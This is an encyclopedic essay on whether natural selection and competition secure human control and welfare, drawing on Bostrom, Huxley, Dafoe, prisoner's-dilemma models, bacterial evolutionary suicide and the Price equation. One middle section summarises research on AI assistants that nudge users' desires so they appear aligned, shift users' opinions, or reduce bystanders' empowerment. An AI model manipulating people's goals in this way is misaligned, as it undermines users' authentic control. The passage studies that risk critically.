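# Whether evolution or competition guarantees human control and welfare in the long run

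## The claim and the terms it uses

Natural selection, market competition, war and rivalry between cultures all make whatever spreads and persists more common, and together they have done much to shape how people live. Philosophers, economists and historians of technology have long disagreed about whether people can rely on these processes for a good future. A good future here means one in which people's lives go well and they keep control, which is the ability to steer their own lives and the course of their society. The question has become more pressing as companies build machines that can do more and more human work.

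The sceptical answer is that no known evolutionary or competitive process ensures human control or welfare in the long run. The sceptic denies that competition would produce the good outcome across the whole range of conditions that people are likely to meet, but need not believe that people will lose control or that their lives will get worse, and can even credit competition with much of the progress so far. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) describes futures in which continued evolution eliminates everything people value, but he states that he is not predicting them. He aims to weaken confidence that evolution leads somewhere good, and he thinks the evidence supports a more agnostic view. Predicting loss would require the further premise that competition will work against people under the conditions ahead, and Bostrom sees no strong reason either to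 accept or to reject that premise.

### Variation, selection and retention

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* discusses. Individuals differ (variation). Some survive and reproduce at higher rates than others in a given environment (selection). Offspring resemble their parents in this respect (heredity, or retention when the subject is not biological). Darwin's example was a population of wolves. Those with longer legs run faster and catch more prey, so they starve less often and leave more young. The young inherit the long legs, which become common over many generations.

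A cultural example is the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect whose members oppose birth control and regard large families as a divine blessing. Bostrom, citing research from the 1950s, says Hutterite women had nine children on average. The variation is in beliefs about family size, the selection is in the number of children, and the retention is through upbringing. As long as most of the children stay in the faith, the belief spreads as these families grow, whatever outsiders think of it.

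Commerce has the same three parts. Suppose one grocery chain installs self-service tills and its rivals do not. If the tills cut its costs, the chain can lower its prices, draw customers away and open more branches with the same tills. Rivals then copy the tills or shrink. The practice spreads partly by growth and partly by imitation, so it can become common without any births or deaths.

A small advantage in copying is enough for one variant to largely replace another. If a variant starts at 1% of a population and leaves 5% more copies in each round than its only rival, the ratio *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the variant's share, grows by a factor of 1.05 per round. The two variants are equally common after about 94 rounds, and the first makes up 99% of the population after about 188. Whether it is pleasant, just or useful to anyone matters to this result only insofar as it affects the rate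 of copying.

The three conditions do not always produce this kind of takeover. If each of two variants does better the rarer it is, both can persist in a stable mixture. The philosopher Samir Okasha has pointed out that high reproduction and faithful inheritance also have to occur in the same individuals. One firm with an unusual working culture might grow so fast that its new branches lose the culture, while another preserves the culture perfectly and never grows. The culture then fails to spread, even though the market contains both success and faithful copying. Philosophers dispute whether changes in customs and ideas count as natural selection in the strict sense. The sceptical position does not depend on the answer, only on the observation that some practices spread or last better than others, for reasons that may have little to do with whether they are good for people.

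### Fitness, competitive pressure and levels of selection

Fitness, in this technical sense, is how well a variant spreads or persists in its environment. A fitter variant is not necessarily a better one. Bostrom gives the example of a plague that kills every mammal on Earth. The pathogen would have proved fitter than its victims, but no one would conclude that this was a good outcome. Fitness also depends on the environment, so a trait that spreads in one environment may die out in another.

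Competitive pressure means that anyone who declines an advantageous practice falls behind rivals who adopt it. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described how it works in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Responding to an old argument among historians that technology merely opens a door and never compels anyone, Dafoe accepted the image and added that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must eventually adopt it or lose resources to that group.

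This pressure can be strong even where few people visibly fail. Dafoe borrows the idea of "vicarious selection" from a historian of aviation. Engineers test wings in a wind tunnel and discard the poor designs there, instead of building every aeroplane and waiting for the bad ones to crash. Governments and firms likewise try to foresee what a rival could do to them and change course in advance. A historian who studies a single decision may therefore see only people with ideas and ambitions, even though the threat of losing narrowed their options from the start.

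Selection also takes place at several levels. Individuals compete for positions inside a firm, firms compete for customers inside a state, and states compete with each other for wealth and security. Behavior that succeeds at one level may do damage at the next. A salesperson who exaggerates can win promotion over honest colleagues while ruining the firm's reputation, and a firm that empties a fishery can beat its domestic rivals and leave the country poorer. Similarly, some genes spread through a population without helping the organisms that carry them to reproduce.

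In Dafoe's scheme, local choices depend mostly on the people who make them. But any way of living that is to last and grow needs resources, so it has to compete economically, and sooner or later it has also had to withstand armed neighbours. In his example, Britain's small local power stations suited a country that valued local self-government, and they survived until their extra cost became too high and Britain moved to a national grid. He also thinks that military competition has declined a great deal in the modern era, though appeals to national security still influence domestic politics. Pressure from military competition, the highest level in his scheme, therefore varies over time, and people have more freedom in some periods than in others.

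A country could tax or ban practices that spread at people's expense, and this might work within its borders. But Bostrom argues that if the restraint makes the country less productive, selection re-emerges at the level of countries, and those without such scruples gain ground. He therefore proposes a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the top. His argument assumes that restraint makes a country less productive and that less scrupulous countries can turn their advantage into dominance, so local restraint can last if either assumption is false.

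### Guarantee, tendency and compatibility

Much confusion about competition comes from failing to distinguish whether a process guarantees a good result, tends to produce it, or is merely compatible with it. For example, a thermostat with an adequate boiler *guarantees* a warm room, because it responds to cold and corrects it in any weather the house is likely to face. Large south-facing windows give the room a *tendency* to be warm, which holds on sunny days. An unheated room that happens to be warm one afternoon shows only that its construction is *compatible* with warmth.

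Biologists draw a related distinction between selection and drift, which is change that comes about by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the fact that one variant reproduced more than another doesn't show whether the difference between them was the cause, or whether a similar outcome would follow if the same situation occurred again. The same question can be asked about human history by imagining it rerun. If competition guaranteed human welfare, nearly every rerun under realistic conditions would end with people living well. If it only tended to promote welfare, the reruns would go well in some kinds of conditions and badly in others. Competition is compatible with welfare if even one run goes well, and the actual past is one such run, since many people have lived well in competitive societies.

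The three relations also call for different evidence. One realistic set of conditions in which the mechanism fails is enough to refute a guarantee, but not a tendency, since its defender can reply that such conditions are rare or easy to avoid. The sceptical claim is worth making even though hardly anything in human affairs comes with a guarantee, because at least one very influential thinker argued that a good outcome was secure. If competition secures a good outcome by itself, there is little reason to steer it and some reason not to try.

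### Spencer's optimism and Huxley's reply

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer concluded in *First Principles* (2nd ed., 1867) that evolution can end only in "the greatest perfection and the most complete happiness". By evolution he meant something much broader than Darwin's mechanism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Spencer* describes it as a universal change from the uniform to the differentiated, in matter, living things and society.

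Spencer argued from physics that everything that moves meets resistance, so every process of change must continue until its forces balance. He applied this to the mind. When circumstances repeatedly demand some kind of action, the action becomes easier and less disagreeable, for the individual or for descendants, until what people want to do matches what their situation requires. He thought society settles in the same way. Swings between tyranny and disorder grow smaller until individuals have no desires that would encroach on others and society keeps only the restraints that its members freely respect.

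Spencer attached some large qualifications. He thought human nature would reach perfect balance only in infinite time, and that everything would finally come to rest as the Sun cooled. He also expected the Earth to fill through the "supplanting of inferior races by the superior races", so his prediction of eventual happiness covered only the survivors and gave no assurance to the people they supplanted.

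Spencer's argument has a deeper problem, which would remain even if one dropped the racial hierarchy and granted the physics. Desires can match circumstances even when the circumstances are bad. People whose wants had shrunk to fit a life of unbroken toil would satisfy Spencer's description of equilibrium. Calling this equilibrium complete happiness assumes that welfare is only the absence of unmet desires. The argument also relies mostly on human nature adapting to conditions, which gives no assurance that people will have a say in what those conditions are.

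The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, attacked this kind of optimism in "Evolution and Ethics", his Romanes Lecture of 1893. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but argued that immoral ones had too, and that the thief follows nature as much as the philanthropist does. Explaining how both kinds of feeling evolved therefore gives no new reason to prefer one to the other. He traced a second mistake to the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" suggests "best". In nature, what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, the same process that produced oak forests might favour lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

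Huxley concluded that the ethical progress of society depends on "combating" the cosmic process, his name for the natural course of things, and not on imitating it. In his view, law and custom serve to make as many people as possible fit to survive. "The theory of evolution encourages no millennial anticipations", he told his audience. But he saw no limit to how far intelligence and will, "organized in common effort", might improve the conditions of life over a period longer than recorded history.

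Huxley conceded in a note to the published lecture that his contrast between nature and ethics was too sharp, because social life and morality are, strictly speaking, part of evolution. Bees, wolves and people have all gained from living in groups, and Huxley compared moral restraint to the governor of a steam engine, a part of the machine that regulates the rest. So selection can produce cooperation as well as ruthlessness, which counts against the view that competition always works against human values. But this does not restore Spencer's guarantee, because cooperation also spreads only where conditions favour it.

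### The Panglossian view

Few people now defend Spencer's physics, but it is easy to share his confidence in a looser form. Life began with simple replicators and has since produced minds, language and reason. In the last few centuries, people have gained longer lives, higher productivity and far more scientific knowledge. One could take this record as good reason to expect evolution, whether biological, cultural or technological, to keep leading in desirable directions. Bostrom calls this belief the "Panglossian view", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, and raises two objections to it.

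Past progress may have been luck. A long record of success does not rule this out, because of an observation selection effect: only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life arises, it dies out before intelligent observers appear. Out of a million such planets, a thousand would still produce observers, all of whom would look back on an unbroken ascent from simple cells to thinking beings. If life almost always succeeded instead, there would be many more observers, but each would see the same kind of record. Since an observer should expect to find a history of success on either hypothesis, finding one does not help to decide between them.

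This step depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, the fact that one exists favours hypotheses that imply more observers, so the optimistic hypothesis would gain support after all. Bostrom's argument takes for granted that one should not reason this way.

The filter applies much less to the gains of the last few centuries than to the long biological history without which no one would be here. People would still have been around to study history if wages and life expectancy had never risen. Recent improvements in welfare are therefore evidence that something went right, despite the luck objection.

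Bostrom's other objection also applies to these gains. Even if past progress was close to inevitable, it might not continue, because the conditions that made it so may change. Huxley's cooling hemisphere is one example. Bostrom's own example is income. Average incomes rose because the economy grew faster than the population, and that depended on how many children people wanted and how slowly humans reproduce, both of which could change. Anyone who argues from past gains to future ones therefore has to identify what produced the past gains and give some reason to think it will last.

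## Human control and human welfare are separate questions

Optimists mostly point to gains in welfare, such as longer lives and higher incomes. A population could make all of these gains under arrangements it never chose and could not change, and a population that governed itself freely could grow poorer. Competition might therefore secure either human control or human welfare without securing the other.

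### Three levels of control

A person has control if they can shape their daily life, for instance by choosing a home, a spouse or a job, and by leaving any of them. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, defines individual agency as the capacity to shape one's own future deliberately by acting on one's surroundings. A people controls its institutions if it can replace its rulers, change its laws and abandon a practice it has come to regret. Humanity as a whole would control its long-run course if it could see roughly where technology and competition were taking it and could choose a different direction.

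Control at one level does not give people control at the next. A resident of an orderly autocracy may choose her own work and friends but have no influence over the law. The citizens of two rival democracies may each vote for an arms budget that they would halve if the other side did the same. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that history is not simply the sum of what people try to do, because a social system can counteract effort in one direction, sometimes with equal force. As an example of an unwelcome trend, he noted evidence that the median person's health and welfare declined between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, although people made every decision along the way.

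### Who "we" are

Anyone who claims that humanity steers its own course has to say who does the steering. Some advocates of genetic and other human enhancement claim that "we can control our own evolution". The philosopher Lantz Miller (2014) found at least four readings of "we" in this claim: all living humans together, a leader who guides the species, each individual acting separately, and a mixture in which the market determines the direction. Miller (2015), in *Anticipating the ultimate innovation, volitional evolution*, looked more closely at what each reading would require.

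If the "we" who would control human evolution means everyone, more than seven billion people have to agree on a direction and then act together for generations. Leaders could direct the effort instead, but they would have to persuade the same billions or impose their will and risk a violent rebellion. Individuals who alter themselves one by one raise fewer logical problems, though it is hard to say what they have done beyond changing their own identities. In the market version, people adopt various techniques until the species has become something different. Miller considers it disingenuous to call this control, since people would only be following their usual habits, which might or might not lead to evolution.

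He also considers a few hundred colleagues who alter their genes and isolate their descendants until a new species forms. The founders impose their will on their offspring rather than evolving themselves. If they want the programme to continue, they must design offspring who will carry it on and cannot reverse the design. Those offspring would then not be choosing their own evolution. The same problem arises outside genetics, because any generation that permanently fixes the long-run course takes that choice away from later generations.

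Miller concludes that people should see their role as something other than controlling evolution. This seems too strong as a conclusion about control in general, because Miller's discussion of leaders leaves out accountable delegation. A country can set its tax law through representatives whom voters can dismiss, without needing unanimity or a dictator. But no comparable procedure yet covers the rivalry between states, so humanity's control over its long-run course is partial at best. Miller's objection to the market reading also holds, because billions of free individual choices do not amount to a choice of the result.

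### What makes a life go well

Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, which may differ from how useful or admirable the life is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, even if they don't feel satisfied or never learn that they got it. Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for people regardless of their attitudes, commonly including friendship, knowledge and achievement as well as happiness.

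For a hedonist, control matters only if having it makes people happier or losing it makes them suffer. The philosopher Robert Nozick tested this view by imagining a machine that could give a person any experience they liked, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank. Most people recoil, and according to Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), the main reason they give is that they want to do things, not just experience doing them. Hedonists reply that the reaction may partly reflect attachment to the status quo, because people are much more willing to stay in the machine if they imagine they are already in it.

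On a desire theory, control is part of the welfare of anyone who wants it, which is nearly everyone to some degree. On an objective list theory, it is part of a person's welfare if autonomy is on the list, even if that person doesn't care about it. On both theories, taking control away can harm people even if they lose nothing else. Control and welfare are still different, because autonomy is at most one part of welfare and a free person can be ill, lonely and poor.

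### Four combinations

The table below covers only control over daily life and institutions, since no group of people has much control over humanity's long-run course. The welfare score excludes control because some theories count control as part of welfare, which would by definition make the lower left cell harder to fill.

| | High welfare | Low welfare |
|---|---|---|
| High control | A prosperous democracy | A self-governing town that lets its water supply fail |
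| Low control | Well-kept pets; people under a benevolent custodian | Prisoners in a forced-labour camp |

The citizens of the prosperous democracy are healthy and safe, choose their own work and can vote their government out. They have plenty of frustrations but also ways to act on them. The prisoners have too little food and no say in how the guards treat them. They may still control small things, such as whom to befriend, so "low" control does not mean none.

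Suppose the town's residents vote, after an open debate, to cut taxes by postponing repairs to the reservoir. The water becomes unsafe and many of them fall ill. Although nobody wanted this outcome, the residents were in control, because control is the ability to steer, even if people use it badly. They had the facts and a real alternative, and they can still vote for the repairs. If the failure bankrupted the town and an outside creditor took over its budget, the town would move to the lower right cell.

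A well-kept dog has food, company and medical care, and its owner decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Most philosophers who write about welfare apply the same theory to people and animals, so it makes sense to say that the dog's life goes well. The dog's life is a poor guide to human life, though, because a dog has no wish to choose its own laws. The human equivalent is a population with a kind custodian who gives them health, safety, friends and interesting pastimes, but decides where they live, how many children they have and what their society does next.

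Some evidence suggests that real people would not do so well under such a custodian. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of what research on employment implies for a future with less work, concludes that people who leave work voluntarily may fare much better than people who leave against their will, even when their material circumstances are the same. If so, meeting people's material needs would not be enough. Loss of choice may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups probably differ in other ways. Someone who loses a job may also lose status, for example, or may already have been unwell. The finding also concerns daily life, and a tactful custodian could leave people's daily choices alone. People might mind much less about losing influence over institutions they rarely think about.

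A society can lose some control over its own affairs and still become better off. Japan opened its ports in the 1850s under threat from American warships, and later became far richer.

### Desires that someone else has shaped

Suppose the custodian finds its people hard to please, so it changes what they want by raising them to dislike politics and love pastimes it can easily supply. A simple desire theory, which adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones, implies that the custodian has made them better off. A stricter version counts only the desires people would have in every outcome being compared. This excludes the implanted desires, but it also excludes tastes people acquire through a good education.

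The case also complicates the idea of control, since these people can do whatever they want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how chatbots affect their users' power over their own lives, draws on a distinction between autonomy as agency, the capacity to pursue goals and influence the world, and autonomy as authenticity, which means that the goals are truly one's own. The custodian's people may keep a good deal of agency within the life it has designed, but they lack authenticity. Control has to include some influence over what one comes to want, because otherwise a custodian could take control away by training people not to miss it.

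Parents, teachers and advertisers all shape people's desires. It seems reasonable to judge such influence by asking whether people could find out how it works, whether they would accept it if they did, and whether they could still change. A good school passes these tests fairly well. The custodian fails the last one if it has also removed the curiosity that might lead people to reconsider.

A similar worry applies to AI. Much safety research aims to build systems that do not deceive users and that act or advise in ways people would judge consistent with their own goals. *Position: Intent-aligned AI Systems Must Optimize for Agency Preservation* (2024) argues that even these systems are not enough, because people's intentions can also be manipulated. If an assistant nudged a user towards easy goals and then achieved them, it would look aligned to anyone who compared the result with what the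 user now wants. The paper proposes evaluating how much agency an interaction will leave people with in the future, and optimising for that explicitly.

An earlier version of the argument, from 2023, included simulations in which artificial agents in simple environments used temporal-difference learning to decide which actions to recommend. This method estimates the value of each situation or action. After each step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of what comes next. The simulations showed that agency loss can occur in such a setting. This might happen if a system recommends an option that gave slightly higher rewards at first. As the user chooses it more often, the system's estimate of its value becomes more settled, and the alternatives drop out of use.

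Simulations like these can show that a loss of agency is possible under the programmer's rules, but not how often it would happen to people, who have friends, second thoughts and other sources of advice. The 2023 version argued that humans lack biological and psychological protection against losing agency, and that AI systems must increasingly do the evaluating for them. If so, people would also hand over the judgement of whether they are still in control. The 2023 version said that designers need to separate agency preservation from other aims at the outset, whereas the 2024 paper says only that this "may need" to happen.

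Later work has made the idea easier to measure. Several papers use a quantity called empowerment, which is the greatest amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry into the later state of the world:

*E* = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later state, *I* is the information that one gives about the other, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing among actions. If each action has only one possible result, *E* is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. Someone with eight reachable outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, and someone with two has 1 bit. Empowerment can be calculated without a theory of what people want, so it ranks eight miserable outcomes above two good ones. On its own, it also would not show that a custodian had changed someone's desires while leaving their options open.

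*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) applied this measure to simulated grids in which an assistant helps one user while a bystander shares the space. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the environments, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. These are also toy worlds, but they show that one person's gain in control can be another's loss even when no one intends harm, a possibility that the argument about a single user's intentions leaves out.

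Evidence about actual people is thinner. *Who's in Charge?* cites an experiment in which the opinions in people's texts shifted when they wrote with an opinionated language model. *HumanAgencyBench* reports results that suggest a tension between training assistants to follow instructions and having them support agency. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes making human power the direct objective of AI systems, without requiring them to know people's goals. It argues from an analysis of stylised situations that such systems would have reason to follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. That they would also be useful is still a working hypothesis.

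### Giving control away for good

People can also give up control knowingly. A country's citizens might vote, without pressure or deception, to let a custodian make all public decisions from then on, with no way to reverse the vote. They would exercise control by voting, but afterwards they would have none over their institutions, and their children would never have had a vote. Respect for the citizens' choice may be a reason to keep the arrangement, even though they would no longer be in charge.

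Reversibility therefore matters as much as consent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means to restore it. Dependence on machines does not by itself meet this definition, and people can have meaningful agency without supervising every action or understanding every part of a system. The paper represents people's influence at a given time as a number between 0 and 1, and treats the probability that they will keep or regain it as a separate quantity. For example, a patient under anaesthetic has almost no influence for an hour or two but is very likely to regain it.

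Newfoundland is a real case of a reversible handover. It was a self-governing dominion with a public debt of about $100 million when the Great Depression brought it close to default. In 1934 it surrendered its constitution to the British Crown, and an unelected commission of civil servants under London's authority governed it for the next fifteen years. In two referendums in 1948, Newfoundlanders could have regained self-government but chose to join Canada. However, Newfoundland had given up self-government under financial pressure, and its chance to regain it depended on Britain's willingness to hold a vote and respect the result, which a people that has handed over control cannot count on.

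### Control as insurance

This dependence should give even a hedonist a reason to care about control. A custodian looks after people because it wants to or because it needs them. Its goodwill can fade, or a successor without that goodwill can replace it. The need can also end. A farmer who depends on a plough horse has less reason to feed it well once he buys a tractor. People with control can respond if their treatment gets worse, without having to rely on someone else to do so. Control therefore protects their future welfare, even if it adds nothing to their welfare today.

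This protection matters more the longer the future is. Suppose the custodian has a 1% chance each decade of turning neglectful or cruel, and nobody can correct it if it does. The chance that people are still well treated after *n* decades is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 37% after a thousand years and under 1% after five thousand. If people could put things right nine times out of ten, the chance of a lasting failure would fall to 0.1% per decade, and the chance that people are still well treated would be about 90% after a thousand years and 61% after five thousand. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the risk never changes. A custodian whose values became more stable over time would do better, but the people under it would need some way of knowing that in advance.

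One objection is that people are also a risk to themselves. A self-governing population can start a ruinous war, and a majority can use its control to make a minority miserable. If self-governing people had a 2% chance per decade of causing a disaster they could not undo, the custodian with its 1% risk would be the safer choice. The insurance argument therefore depends on how the risk of human error compares with the risk of error by the custodian. Those who distrust human judgement have a serious case, especially if weapons keep getting more destructive. But they would still have to explain how fallible people could pick a trustworthy custodian, since people could not correct a bad choice after handing over control.

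Giving up control can also be worthwhile in less dramatic cases. Passengers leave the flying to the pilot, and states give up some freedom of action when they sign a treaty. Most people would think it foolish to refuse all such bargains. But passengers can choose another airline next time, and states can usually withdraw from treaties. People who transfer control permanently also lose the ability to undo the bargain if they later find it was a bad one.

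## The argument from selection, premise by premise

The sceptical case against relying on competition has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Selection makes more common whatever spreads or persists better than its rivals.
2. What spreads or persists best need not be what gives people control or welfare.
3. The two coincide only while some link holds them together, so that what is good for people also spreads better.
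4. Such links depend on conditions that can change.
5. Therefore selection does not guarantee human control or welfare in the long run.

Hardly anyone disputes that selection favours what spreads, since that is what the word means here, but how much of history it explains is open to doubt. In biology, selection can lower even the reproductive success of the population it acts on. This is good reason to doubt an optimist who accepts that fitness and human good are different things but suspects that they rarely diverge.

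### Selection can lower average fitness

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 point each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

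Biologists turn the game into a model of selection by treating points as offspring. Suppose that every member of a large population either always cooperates or always defects, that they pair off at random, and that offspring take after their parents. Replicator dynamics, the standard model of this process, gives each type's share in the next generation:

new share = old share × (payoff of the type ÷ average payoff of the population)

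If *x* is the share of cooperators, a cooperator gets 3*x* on average and a defector gets 1 + 4*x*. Defectors always get 1 + *x* more, so the share of cooperators falls in every generation. The population's average payoff is 1 + 3*x* − *x*², which falls as *x* falls. With 90% cooperators, cooperators get 2.7, defectors get 4.6 and the population average is 2.89.

| Generation | Share of cooperators | Average payoff |
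|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 4 | 48% | 2.21 |
| 6 | 16% | 1.45 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

The average approaches 1 as defectors take over. Nothing outside the population changes, and in every generation the type with more offspring becomes more common.

This seems to contradict a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which people often take to mean that selection always raises average fitness. *Self-extinction through optimizing selection* (Parvinen and Dieckmann, 2013) sets out the modern reading, in which the theorem covers only the direct effect of selection and leaves out the indirect effect of evolution changing everyone's environment.

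Both effects occur in the dilemma. In the first generation, the share of cooperators drops from 90% to 84%. If payoffs had stayed the same, this shift towards defectors, the more fertile type, would have raised the average payoff from 2.89 to 3.00, as the theorem implies. But with fewer cooperators to meet, a cooperator's payoff falls from 2.7 to 2.52 and a defector's from 4.6 to 4.36, so the average drops to 2.82.

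Replicator dynamics tracks each type's share of the population, not the population's size, so it does not show whether the population survives. A population that averages one offspring each only replaces itself. If one offspring in five died young, whatever its type, a population of cooperators would still multiply by 2.4 each generation, while a population of defectors would shrink by a fifth each generation until it died out.

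### Populations that evolve to extinction

Biologists call it evolutionary suicide when selection drives a viable population to extinction. Darwin thought natural selection "will never produce in a being anything injurious to itself". Parvinen and Dieckmann call such views Panglossian and say evolutionary biologists abandoned them long ago, although biologists found detailed mechanisms for self-extinction only in recent decades.

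In *Putting theory to the test*, Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024) produced a collapse of this kind in the laboratory. They grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* on gelatin, which the cells cannot use until an enzyme breaks it down outside the cell. Normal cells secrete the enzyme, and any nearby cell can eat the digested gelatin. The researchers also used a mutant that doesn't make the enzyme. On its own, the mutant cannot grow on gelatin, but among normal cells it eats what they have digested and saves the resources needed to make the enzyme.

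Most laboratory cultures could not show a collapse even if cheaters caused one, because cheaters in a closed flask may stop growth but the existing cells remain. Lynn and colleagues used a chemostat, a vessel into which fresh medium flows while culture flows out at the same rate. Theirs held 100 ml and replaced 12 ml an hour, so the bacteria had to double about every six hours to replace those washed out. Populations of enzyme producers stayed dense in runs of about eight days, but populations that included the mutant collapsed completely.

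The mechanism resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Enzyme producers spend part of their energy on the enzyme, so cheaters grow faster where the two live together. The ratio of cheaters to producers keeps rising until too few producers remain to sustain the population. *Tragedy of the Commons in the Chemostat* (2017) proves that, in a mathematical model of such a system, a population that would otherwise persist dies out if it contains even a tiny number of cheaters.

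Real populations behave less uniformly than the theorem implies. The share of cheaters changed in very different ways in the four mixed cultures, which Lynn and colleagues explain by new mutations that made cheaters fitter still. One culture behaved so differently that they left it out of their analysis of these mutants. They also say that direct evidence of collapse is rare. Some of the other evidence comes from *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose cells gather when they starve and form hardy spores. Fiegna and Velicer (2003), in *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, put mixtures of cheaters and normal cells through repeated cycles of starvation and regrowth, and described both persistence and "self-induced extinction". According to *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*, cheaters in this species have repeatedly spread in laboratory experiments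 and in some cases caused large crashes or extinctions.

Extinction does not require some individuals to cheat on others. Parvinen and Dieckmann model consumers that live on a resource which can no longer sustain itself once it becomes too scarce. If the consumers do not interfere with each other directly, the growth rate of a rare newcomer is

*r* = *e* × *s* × *N* − *m*

where *s* is how intensively the newcomer harvests, *N* is the average amount of the resource, *e* is the efficiency with which it turns food into offspring, and *m* is its death rate. Whatever the value of *N*, a higher *s* gives a higher *r*, so selection always favours harder harvesting. Once the hardest harvesters have taken over and their numbers have levelled off, *r* is zero and *N* equals *m*/(*e* × *s*). Doubling the intensity therefore halves what is left of the resource.

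In Parvinen and Dieckmann's model, evolution improves consumers' ability to live on a depleted resource. They call such selection "optimizing" because it maximises a definite quantity, yet it destroys the population. Above a certain intensity, both resource and consumers die out. The extinction is sudden even though the traits change gradually, and strong swings in numbers are the only warning.

Such cases are harder to establish in nature, because an extinction usually has several possible causes. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of evolution above the species level, lists candidates for a milder conflict, in which selection favours individuals with traits that make their species more likely to die out. These traits include large bodies in mammals, self-fertilisation in plants and asexual reproduction in animals.

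Populations also have many ways to escape evolutionary suicide. Lynn and colleagues mention bacteria that poison cheaters, keep some of the public good for themselves, or live in clusters where cooperators mostly meet each other. In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that needed a shared compound to survive a lethal stress, and found that a crash caused by cheaters can help rescue cooperation. This could happen, for example, if the crash leaves small, scattered groups and only the groups that happen to contain no cheaters regrow. So evolutionary suicide is far from inevitable, but selection by itself does not prevent it. Whether a population escapes depends on its spatial structure and on what its members can do to cheaters.

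### Welfare can fall while fitness rises

In the prisoner's dilemma everyone ends up with fewer offspring. A society could also go wrong in a way that leaves no mark on its numbers, by growing faster while its members live worse. The Price equation, which George Price derived while working on genetics in London, makes it possible to calculate how selection changes the average of any trait. Let *z* be the welfare of people in a given way of life and *w* its growth factor, which is the number of people who follow it in the next generation for each one who follows it now. Let *Z* and *W* be the averages of *z* and *w* over the whole population. Then

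change in *Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w* × Δ*z*)/*W*

The covariance, Cov(*w*, *z*), is positive if the ways of life that grow faster are also better to live, and negative if they are worse. The term that contains it is the effect of selection. The other term is the effect of transmission, where Δ*z* is the change in welfare from one generation to the next within the same way of life, and E is the average over the population.

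Suppose that half of a population lives a leisurely life with a welfare of 8, and their numbers hold steady (*w* = 1.0). The other half lives a busy life with a welfare of 5, and their numbers grow by a fifth in each generation (*w* = 1.2). Children live as their parents did, so the transmission term is zero. Average welfare is 6.5 and the average growth factor is 1.1. The covariance is the average of *w* × *z* (7) minus the product of the two averages (1.1 × 6.5 = 7.15), or −0.15. Dividing this by 1.1 gives a change of about −0.14. Average welfare therefore falls from 6.5 to about 6.36 in one generation, while the average growth factor rises from 1.1 to about 1.11. After ten generations, busy people make up 86% of the population and average welfare is 5.4.

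Nobody in this example becomes worse off. The leisurely are as numerous and as happy as before, and the busy may have lives well worth living. Total welfare rises by about 8% in the first generation, so someone who cares about total rather than average welfare could welcome the change. The change is harder to welcome if land is limited and the busy displace the leisurely, or if parents have to give up leisure to feed their children.

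Transmission can offset selection. If better medicine, for example, raised the welfare of the busy from 5 to 5.25 within a generation, the transmission term would be +0.14 and average welfare would stay at 6.5. Any larger improvement would raise the average. A society can therefore become happier over several centuries even though selection keeps favouring its less happy members, as long as learning and reform raise welfare faster than selection lowers it. The transmission term can also be negative, for instance if each generation inherits a more polluted country.

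The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any population but can't be used to predict anything without data on welfare and growth. If the leisurely had grown by a fifth instead, average welfare would have risen to about 6.64. The equation does give the "link" in the argument an exact meaning. Selection raises average welfare when the covariance between welfare and growth is positive, and the definitions of welfare and growth don't guarantee that it is. The same is true of control. If workplaces run by their members expanded more slowly than workplaces run by a single owner, the share of workers with a say in how they worked would fall, even if no workplace changed its rules.

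### Why pain, anxiety and fading satisfaction persist

The human capacity for pain is a case in which selection has not maximised welfare. Pain makes an animal pull back from a flame and rest an injured leg. People born unable to feel it often injure themselves badly without noticing. An animal that felt less pain might enjoy its life more, but it would probably leave fewer offspring, so the capacity for pain persists.

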